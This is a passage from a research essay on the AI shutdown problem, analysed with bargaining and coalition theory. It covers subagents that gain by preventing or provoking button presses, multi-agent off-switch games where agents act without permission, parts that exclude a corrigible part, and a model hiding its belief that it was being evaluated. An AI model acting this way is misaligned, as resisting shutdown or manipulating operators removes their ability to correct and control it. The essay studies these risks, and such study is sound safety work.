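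Now suppose the agent can behave alarmingly, which lowers both values by 0.02 but makes the operators more likely to press the button:

| Behaviour | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Alarming | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Alarming | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Alarming | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Alarming | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Alarming behaviour pays once it raises the chance of a press by more than 0.05. A.H. gives the general condition, which in slightly different notation is

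δ > [εp + Δ(1 − p)] / (v_P − v_N + Δ − ε).

Here p is the original chance of a press and δ is the increase. The agent's values with and without a press are v_P and v_N, and the action lowers them by ε and Δ. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.4, or 0.05.

The shutdown part in this example benefits from a press, so the designer might raise c_M to 1 to make that part indifferent. The agent's value is then 0.8 with a press and 1 without one, so the agent gains by preventing presses. If it can reduce the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.02 by giving up 0.01 of value whether or not a press occurs, its expected value rises from 0.98 to 0.986. The task part is better off, and the shutdown part has no reason to object because it gets 1 either way. A part that cares only about obedience after a press therefore cannot make the agent corrigible. C would also have to object to interference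 with the operators' decision.

The incentive to interfere disappears only if the two cases are worth exactly the same, which here means setting c_M to 0.8. But the right c_M depends on how much of the task's value a shutdown would preserve, so it changes as the agent works. If stopping halfway would preserve only 0.3, c_M would have to be 0.3. Soares and colleagues noted a similar problem, in which an agent that starts out indifferent wins the lottery and then has a reason to avoid shutdown.

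A.H.'s formula differs slightly from the standard Nash bargaining solution. It takes the expected value of a product rather than the product of expected gains, and in effect treats having no deal as worth 0 to both parts. Multiplying the expected utilities instead, while still valuing no deal at 0, does not solve the problem. In the first example, the task part's expected utility is 0.98 and the shutdown part's is 0.46, so their product is 0.451. If alarming behaviour doubles the chance of a press to 0.2, the expected utilities become 0.916 and 0.52, and the product rises to 0.476.

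A.H. suggests that a different bargaining solution might succeed, perhaps one that does not turn the whole agent into a utility maximiser. This would not help in the second example, because preventing a press benefits the task part at no cost to the shutdown part. Any bargain that takes all such gains would include it.

### A more general theorem

Thornley derived a similar result without assuming that the agent has parts. In Thorstad's restatement, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop it from being pressed, or try to press it. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

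The theorem needs six assumptions. Five concern consistent preferences and planning, such as that an agent which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. If a bargain between A, B and C produced an agent that met all six, the theorem would apply to it, however much influence C had.

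One response is to design an agent that has no preference between the two cases, rather than one that values them equally. A small bonus for one case would make an agent that valued them equally prefer that case, but an agent with no preference could remain undecided. Wentworth credits Thornley's work on this idea with suggesting subagents. Two subagents that each have a veto can produce this lack of preference, because the agent as a whole prefers neither option when they disagree.

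Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way while collecting coins on small grids. In a simplified example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The trained agent chooses a length at random and collects as many coins as it can in that time. Thorstad objects that it would still choose at random even if the longer run offered vastly more coins. This is a loss if the extra time is harmless, but an agent that always sought more time would be the most likely to resist shutdown.

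### Planning as if the button were fixed

Wentworth commented on A.H.'s post that the main missing piece was the do() operation. With it, the task part plans as if the shutdown button will not be pressed, and the shutdown part plans as if it certainly will be.

This removes the incentive to interfere in both examples. In the first, alarming behaviour reduces the task part's utility from 1 to 0.95 if nobody presses the button. The shutdown part gets 1 either way, because it already assumes a press. In the second, the task part would give up 0.01 to prevent something it assumes will not happen.

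Treating the button's state as fixed also solves the coin-toss problem from 2015, in which an agent gains by building an arm that shuts it down after tails. Soares and colleagues compared that mistake to evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence of and which critics say recommends "managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. If the task part treats the button as unpressed whatever happens, the coin still lands on tails half the time. Watching the toss and building the arm are then both worth 5, so the task part gains nothing by building the arm.

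However, the parts plan on assumptions that may be false. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that this leads the agent to make bad bets, which violates the requirement to pursue the task well. Wentworth acknowledged that the design probably has the usual weaknesses of causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause. These weaknesses appear when someone has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Wentworth suggested also fixing the state of every simulated copy of the button, but did not work out the details.

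In the same thread, Wentworth expects that if the parts combine into a single utility maximiser, the probability it appears to assign to a button press will mostly reflect the parts' relative bargaining power rather than the evidence. An agent with a powerful C would then act as if a press were likely, even if the operators hardly ever pressed the button, and might spend a lot of effort preparing for one.

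### When a shutdown request is information

Thorstad argues that the theorem about buttons leaves out what an agent learns from being asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that wants to continue might change its mind when asked to stop, because the request suggests that continuing would do harm. It might also care about respecting the request, which would violate the sixth assumption. Both responses require the agent to give some weight to what people want.

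*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models how information can make an agent defer. A robot can act immediately without human oversight, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0 to the human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but is unsure what the action is worth to them.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 7. So the robot waits, even though it thinks the action is probably good. But if the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would act.

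If the robot is confident, even a small rate of human error can make acting better than waiting for the human's decision. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, and waiting is worth 9.9 if the human never errs. If the human mistakenly blocks one good action in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

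Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact threshold for a common version of the model. The agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human approves an action worth u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), so a larger β means more mistakes. The agent waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

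If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without permission when μ is above that range and switches itself off when μ is below it. Doubling only σ widens the range to between −2 and 2, and doubling only β narrows it to between −0.25 and 0.25.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the agent's uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many options, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. The researchers also note that an agent that could learn about the human's preferences in another way might disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

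Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection. Suppose the designers mistakenly tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. It might learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty would not include the possibility that the designers had given it the wrong kind of goal.

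Nothing in the off-switch game has the goal of shutting down. If the same reasoning held for an agent's parts, A and B might defer to the operators even without C, as long as they were unsure what the operators wanted and trusted their judgement. Their deference would weaken as they became more confident that they knew what the operators wanted.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

A group of agents can fail to defer even if each agent would defer on its own. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) treated the off-switch game as the one-player case of a larger model, but its results covered only two simple games. Agrawal and colleagues study a more general version with two agents and one human. Each agent chooses to act, wait or switch off, without knowing what the other will choose.

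An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is off. The definition of group corrigibility uses Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions:

- Both agents waiting is an equilibrium.
- In every equilibrium without random choices, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.

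A single equilibrium in which an agent strictly prefers to act is therefore enough to make the group incorrigible.

If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, two individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. Agent 2's choice then adds the same expected amount to each of agent 1's options, so it cannot change which option agent 1 prefers. The human's imperfect decision about two proposals also splits into a separate decision about each. This result holds for any beliefs about the actions' values and any number of agents.

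The result can fail if the actions interact. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the total value is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Their expected payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first:

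| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent were off, each agent would wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if both plan to wait, agent 1 can gain 0.02 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, since it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. In the only equilibrium, both launch their campaigns without permission, although each would expect more if both waited.

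Agent 1 dislikes waiting when agent 2 acts because the manager might then run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. We can tell whether agent 1 will wait by applying the single-agent threshold to the difference its own campaign makes, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold is half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 acts. If the manager made fewer mistakes and β fell to 0.4, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and agent 1 would wait. Agent 2 would also prefer to wait if agent 1 acted.

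This failure requires human error. A perfectly rational manager would always choose the best available outcome, so waiting could never be worse than acting, however the campaigns interacted. With an imperfect manager, even a small interaction can matter. Suppose each agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, and the two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15. An agent on its own would wait, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. But if one agent acts, the other's action is worth 0.55, so it acts too.

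Agrawal and colleagues used a different example in an earlier version of the paper, in which two countries' AI systems detect a cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act gets more by acting than by waiting. The group is therefore incorrigible by definition, even though both systems would wait if each expected the other to.

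### From separate agents to an agent's parts

The same effect could arise between the task parts in the first section's example, where A and B could each secure 2 alone and 8 together, a bonus of 4. Suppose those figures are expected values, the bonus is certain, and each part waits for approval if it expects its contribution to be worth 3 or less. A would wait if B were off, because A would contribute only 2. If B were already acting, A would contribute 6, so it would act too. The bonus would therefore give A and B a reason to bypass the operators as well as a reason to cooperate.

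The reassuring result for additive values would not help much here. It would apply if A and B earned only 4 together, but then they would have no surplus to bargain over. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that values are approximately additive, but for an agent's parts, that might mean giving up some of the benefits of combining them.

The analogy is limited because the agents in the off-switch game can each act independently, whereas A and B might be able to act only through a joint decision. If the agent could do nothing without C's approval, A could not rush ahead out of fear of what B might do. The game becomes more relevant if a part can bypass the joint decision, which is the "break out" problem that Wentworth and Lorell left unsolved.

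The agents also receive the same actual payoff and disagree only about what it will be, whereas A, B and C have different goals and divide a surplus in the running game. Sharing information might reduce the disagreement about the campaigns, but wouldn't always solve the problem. In the example with the bonus of 0.15, both agents can have identical beliefs and still act without permission.

The failure also depends on the agents being unable to make binding agreements. In the advertising example, an enforceable promise to wait would raise agent 1's expected payoff from −0.10 to 0.39 and agent 2's from 0.10 to 0.40. Because the core assumes that agents can make such agreements, it would not predict that both agents act. But binding agreements would also let A and B promise each other to ignore C. Agrawal and colleagues leave communication, commitments and changing beliefs for future work, and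 note that richer interactions could make group corrigibility easier or harder to achieve.

Waiting for approval is also a narrower form of corrigibility than obeying a command to stop. An agent might wait before starting a task but resist an interruption later, when it has more to lose. The game assumes that the human knows what each action is worth, so an agent cannot gain by misleading them, but real operators would often depend on the agent for that information. A, B and C could agree to wait for approval and still present their plan in a way that made the operators less likely to stop it.

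## Do real AI systems contain parts that behave like coalition members?

The theory so far assumes that the parts A, B and C are already identified. That is reasonable for a system built from several language models, because its designers gave each model separate instructions. A single neural network does not come with its parts labeled, so researchers have looked for parts by splitting the network's output probabilities into components and by grouping neurons that depend on each other.

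### Parts as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the part favours. A part's welfare is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. The paper uses the logarithm because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

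The parts combine by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, we raise each part's probability to the power of that part's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. This matches how most modern networks produce their output. The last layer scores each possible next token, and the network exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities, so adding two sets of scores multiplies the corresponding probabilities, up to rescaling.

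A part gains by joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Suppose the only two outcomes after a shutdown command are stopping and continuing. One part gives stopping a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.6, and the pool weights the two parts equally. Their odds of stopping are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The pool's odds are the geometric mean of these, about 3.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.79.

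| Part's own probability of stopping | Expected welfare alone | Expected welfare in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | −0.60 |

The part at 0.6 gains and the part at 0.9 loses. If the pool stops with probability x and part i would stop with probability x_i, the part's gain is

(x − x_i) · log[x_i / (1 − x_i)].

A part that leans towards stopping therefore gains only if the pool leans further towards stopping than the part does. The pool always lies between the two parts, so the part with the stronger leaning must lose, and if they lean in opposite directions, both lose. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the pool is at 0.6. The first part's welfare falls from −0.33 to −0.98, and the second's from −0.50 to −1.05.

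A third outcome can change this. Suppose the agent can also save its work and then stop:

| Outcome | Task part | C | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the work, then stop | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Finish the task first | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Stop at once | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

Both parts' welfare rises from −0.33 to −0.20. Each part nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the pool concentrates on the outcome they both favour. Lee and colleagues prove that distributions like these exist for any number of parts and any weights, as long as no part has all the weight.

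However, these two parts already almost agreed. If each gave 0.49 to saving first, 0.5 to its own alternative and 0.01 to the other's, the pool would choose saving first 78% of the time, but each part's welfare would fall from −0.74 to −1.15. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of parts, no choice of weights makes every member better off.

### Is shutdown a choice between two outcomes?

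Agents usually have more than two options after a shutdown command. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, for example, Kimi K3 delayed stopping so it could submit its repair first. Operators may care only whether the agent stops, in which case saving first and stopping at once count as the same outcome. In the example above, the task part would then give stopping a probability of 0.9 and C would give it 0.999, so C would lose from any pool of the two.

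So the same two parts both gain under one description of the outcomes but not under the other. Which description is right depends on C's goal. If C cares only that the agent stops when told to, the result for two outcomes applies. If C also cares about how the agent stops, there may be room for a compromise.

### A pool that benefits everyone can still be unstable

Lee and colleagues compare each part's welfare in the pool with its welfare alone. The core sets a stricter test, because a group of parts might do better by leaving together. Suppose A and B each give 0.898 to saving first, 0.1 to finishing their own task first, and 0.001 to each of the remaining outcomes. C gives 0.6 to saving first, 0.398 to stopping at once, and 0.001 to finishing either task. With equal weights, their expected welfare is:

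| Who controls the agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part considered alone | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.69 |
| A, B and C | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| A and B | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.65 |

All three parts gain by pooling, but A and B would gain slightly more without C, so they would have a reason to exclude it if they could.

Logarithmic pooling gives C some protection. A part with any nonzero weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of 0, because the pool's probability is then also 0. A network that exponentiates its scores never produces an exact 0, so in practice C's power to block an outcome depends on its weight. Suppose A would continue with probability 0.9 and C with probability one in a million. With equal weights, the agent continues only 0.3% of the time. If C has a tenth of the weight, the agent continues 64% of the time.

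Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, has the same effect as choosing a part at random and letting it decide, like the lottery Newberry and Ord propose. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some parts without harming others, however many outcomes there are.

### Strengthening one persona can strengthen its opposite

Lee and colleagues also apply the model to personas, which are patterns of behaviour that a language model can adopt. If developers increase the weight of a benevolent persona but keep the language model's overall behaviour close to what it was, then under the theorem's conditions, the weight of an opposing persona must rise to cancel the increase. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for small changes and with the same limit on how much the language model may change, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces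 bad outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone.

By analogy, training that strengthened C could also strengthen a part that resists shutdown, if the training kept the agent's behaviour almost fixed. But developers strengthen C to change what the agent does after a command, and once they allow that change, nothing has to cancel it. Lee and colleagues also caution that their personas are directions in a probability model and need not correspond to identifiable circuits in a network.

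### Coalitions of neurons

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) looked for coalitions inside trained networks. They used a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who else is in its own coalition. The players do not divide a total, so the game doesn't require transferable utility. An outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one coalition. It is core-stable if no group of players would all strictly prefer forming their own coalition to staying in their current ones.

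Some hedonic games have no stable partition. Suppose A prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Each prefers any pair to the group of three, and the group of three to being alone. If A and B form a pair, B leaves A for C. C then leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each neuron judges a group by its favourite partners in it, and prefers the smaller group when two groups contain the same favourite partners. Under this rule, A, B and C would stay together, because each would have its favourite partner. The stability of the neurons' coalitions therefore depends partly on this assumption.

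They studied three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, after fine-tuning them to score how well documents match search queries. The fine-tuning changed only the feed-forward blocks of layers 7 to 14. They measured the affinity between two neurons in two ways:

- Activity: how strongly the neurons' activity is correlated, multiplied by a factor that is larger when their output weights point in different directions.
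- Removal: how far the effect of removing both neurons differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one.

"Removing" a neuron here means resetting it to its weights before fine-tuning.

There are too many possible groups to check them all, so the algorithm samples 800,000 groups of 2 to 10 neurons and keeps the best tenth. It then picks each neuron's three best partners from the groups in the sample. When a set of neurons is linked by these picks and none of their picks is outside the set, the algorithm makes the set a coalition, sets it aside, and repeats the process with the remaining neurons. The method is designed to give a 90% chance that no more than a tenth of randomly drawn groups would gain by breaking away, which is much weaker than a guarantee that no group would.

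The resulting coalitions mattered more to the models' performance than groups found by ordinary clustering. On Chowdhury and colleagues' two measures of synergy, the coalitions scored 0.29 and 0.49 higher than the clusters. For the task of ranking documents, the ranges across the three models were:

| How the neurons were grouped | Drop in ranking score when one group is removed | Match with a known search statistic (R²) |
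|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Clustering | 0.03–0.04 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Hedonic game, activity | 0.09–0.10 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Hedonic game, removal | 0.14–0.17 | 0.63–0.67 |

It is less clear that these neurons cooperate. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a positive removal score as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy, but their printed formula implies the reverse. Suppose two neurons do the same job, so that removing either one causes no drop but removing both causes a drop of 0.5. Their score is +0.5. If instead neither neuron works without the other, removing one or both causes the same drop of 0.5, and their score is −0.5. Unless the sign is a misprint, the method favours neurons that can replace each other. In a coalition game, such players compete for a place, like the shoemakers with spare right shoes. Groups of substitutes would also explain the large drops,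 since removing a whole group removes every backup at once.

Few of the coalitions also lasted from one layer to the next. In the ranking task, fewer than 9% did, while 51% to 76% vanished and the rest split. Chowdhury and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, partly because a layer also directly influences layers beyond the next one. They also left out attention and interactions among more than two neurons, and assigned each neuron to a single coalition, though some neurons have several roles.

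None of the tasks involved shutdown. The researchers calculated the neurons' "preferences" from weights and activity. They say that neurons are not literally rational, and suggest that training acts like natural selection, preserving groups of neurons that are useful together. But training selects for the performance of the whole network. A neuron gains nothing when its coalition excludes another neuron, whereas A and B exclude C to gain control or compute.

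### Systems made of several language models

Language models that work as a team can state preferences about their partners. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 episodes in which six agents formed groups to answer questions. Two agents used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 and two used Llama 3. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to move to another group, and one of them could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

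The resulting partition was Nash-stable if no single agent preferred to switch groups or work alone. Partitions were Nash-stable in 41.8% of episodes when the agents only stated a preference, 58.4% when they reasoned step by step first, and 73.2% when they were prompted to compare skills, expected performance and the cost of coordination. Random grouping gave 28.3%.

Guo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to consistency. The share of repeated questions that got the same answer rose from 64% with the simplest prompt to 86% with the most detailed one. In one unstable episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group. A partition can be stable even if an agent consistently makes a poor choice, but not if the agent keeps changing its choice. For C, this suggests that a fixed rule about which partners to accept could be more useful than clever bargaining.

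However, the agents' choices do not seem to follow the study's payoffs. Guo and colleagues define a group's value as its combined skill minus a coordination cost that grows with its size, and each member receives an equal share. With their published skill scores, each agent would receive between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, but no more than 0.19 in any pair. Larger groups would give each member even less, so agents that maximised this payoff would all work alone. Because the stability test asked the agents what they preferred, the 73.2% measures how often they reached a stable arrangement under their stated preferences, not how often they found the one with the highest payoff. The models also date from 2024, and the theory assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully.

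Nash stability is also the wrong test for a takeover. In the running game, an equal split among A, B and C is Nash-stable because no part earns anything alone, but A and B would gain by leaving together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which models coalitions of 4, 8 and 16 language-model agents, also warns that a Nash-stable partition may contain groups that would gain by leaving together.

In many systems, the agents don't choose who joins. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes a router that chooses a team for each task, adding an agent only if the agent's expected contribution exceeds the cost of running it. In a simulation with eight candidates, the router used about two on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, compared with 38.8% for using all eight. The simulation used artificial values,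 not real language models.

A router like this could leave out a corrigible agent without any bargaining or conflict. If shutdown requests are rare, that agent contributes nothing to most tasks and still costs something to run. But Eslami's formula subtracts a penalty for the risk of unsafe actions, so a designer could set this penalty high enough to keep the agent in the team. Exempting the agent from the router's decision would be simpler.

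Eslami also points out that Shapley's result about convex games does not apply to such teams, because agents with overlapping skills usually contribute less as the team grows. A fair division may therefore be unstable.

These systems come closest to the games in the theory, because their members can compare options and respond to offers. But we can learn little about the inside of a single network from their behaviour, or from that of the bargainers in Ali's experiments.

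### Are the parts of a network players?

The most serious objection is that the same behaviour fits many different sets of parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent with no zero probabilities can be divided into any number of distinct parts, whatever weights the analyst chooses, provided at least two parts have some weight. Suppose an agent stops after 80% of commands. With equal weights, each of these pairs would produce exactly that behaviour:

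| One part stops | The other part stops |
|---|---|
| 94% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 97% of the time | 33% of the time |
| 99.94% of the time | 1% of the time |

The first row describes a corrigible part beside an indifferent one. The last row describes a strongly corrigible part in conflict with one that nearly always continues. We cannot determine which description is right from how often the agent stops, and an agent with no parts could stop just as often.

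Coalition theory gives different predictions depending on how we divide an agent into parts. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, parts A, B and C, with powers of 5, 4 and 3, all stay together. If we instead describe A as two parts with powers of 2.6 and 2.4, the model predicts that these two and C will expel B. Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem because splitting a part leaves the pool unchanged, as long as the pieces combine into the original. But Lee and colleagues show that a part can gain from joining a pool while one of its subparts loses.

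Kulveit's test is one way to choose between divisions of a network into parts. A division is useful if it helps predict what the network does in new situations, rather than only redescribing behaviour we have already seen.

Parts may also change with context. The pooling model describes an agent at one moment, but the agent's probabilities change with every new token. Something that acts like C might appear only when the prompt mentions shutdown. Coalition theory assumes that the same players exist before, during and after a bargain, but a part that first appeared with the command could not have made an earlier deal with A and B.

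A part may also have a stable effect without being able to plan, like Minsky's simplest agents. A circuit that makes stopping more likely after a command could not reject an offer or foresee a betrayal, however high its Shapley value. Predictions that depend on foresight, such as B protecting C because it fears A, would not apply to such a circuit.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers now focus less on finding a network's complete set of parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to decompose networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering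 to more directly useful problems.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If parts of such a model reached a compromise about shutdown, the written reasoning might not show it, and researchers would have to inspect the model's internal activity to detect it.

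Researchers can now read some of that activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

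Such tools might show that a model represents an unfinished task when a shutdown command arrives. This would reveal a conflict between considerations, but a single decision-maker can have such a conflict too. To show that the model has separate parts, researchers would need to intervene on one part and predict how the others respond.

### An experiment on shutdown decisions

Researchers could avoid the problem of dividing a network by building the parts themselves. They could train three separate sets of add-on weights, or modules, for one language model: A for writing software, B for collecting data, and C for obeying shutdown commands. They could then run the agent on the same set of sessions under all eight combinations of modules switched on or off. Some sessions would include a genuine shutdown command at a random moment.

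For each combination S, the researchers would record how much of A's task the agent finished, how much of B's data it collected, and how often it obeyed. These three scores would replace the single number v(S), because there is no obvious common scale for obeyed commands and finished software. A group would block the arrangement of all three parts if each of its members scored better without the parts outside the group.

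Suppose the agent with all three modules completes 70% of A's work and 70% of B's, and obeys 98% of commands. With C switched off, it completes 74% of A's work and 73% of B's, but obeys only 60% of commands. A and B both do better without C, so the pair would block the three-module coalition. If the agent completed only 66% of B's work without C, only A would gain, and the pair would not block.

The experiment would need many sessions because current models rarely disobey. The lowest average rate that Biyani and colleagues found was 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from that rate to 1.6%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,900 sessions that include a command for each combination. All eight combinations would take about 23,000 sessions, which is fewer than Biyani and colleagues ran.

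Switching C off shows what A and B can do without it, but to take control of the agent they would have to override C while it was active. In separate runs, the researchers could leave all three modules on and alter the network's activity to push A and B towards continuing. If the agent then ignored commands despite C, A and B would count as a winning coalition. The result would depend on the size of the push, so the push should stay within the range seen in ordinary sessions.

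These measurements would provide the numbers for a coalition game, but they would not show that the modules behave like coalition members. To test that, the researchers could use the backup-circuit test described earlier and see whether the agent obeyed fewer commands once A and B could do better without C. A and B would need a way to detect this improvement, such as training sessions with C turned off.

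Even a positive result could have a simpler explanation, since a single decision-maker might also learn that disobedience had become more rewarding. The researchers would need a comparison agent with one module trained on all three goals. If that agent changed its behaviour in the same way, they would have no reason to explain the change as bargaining between parts.
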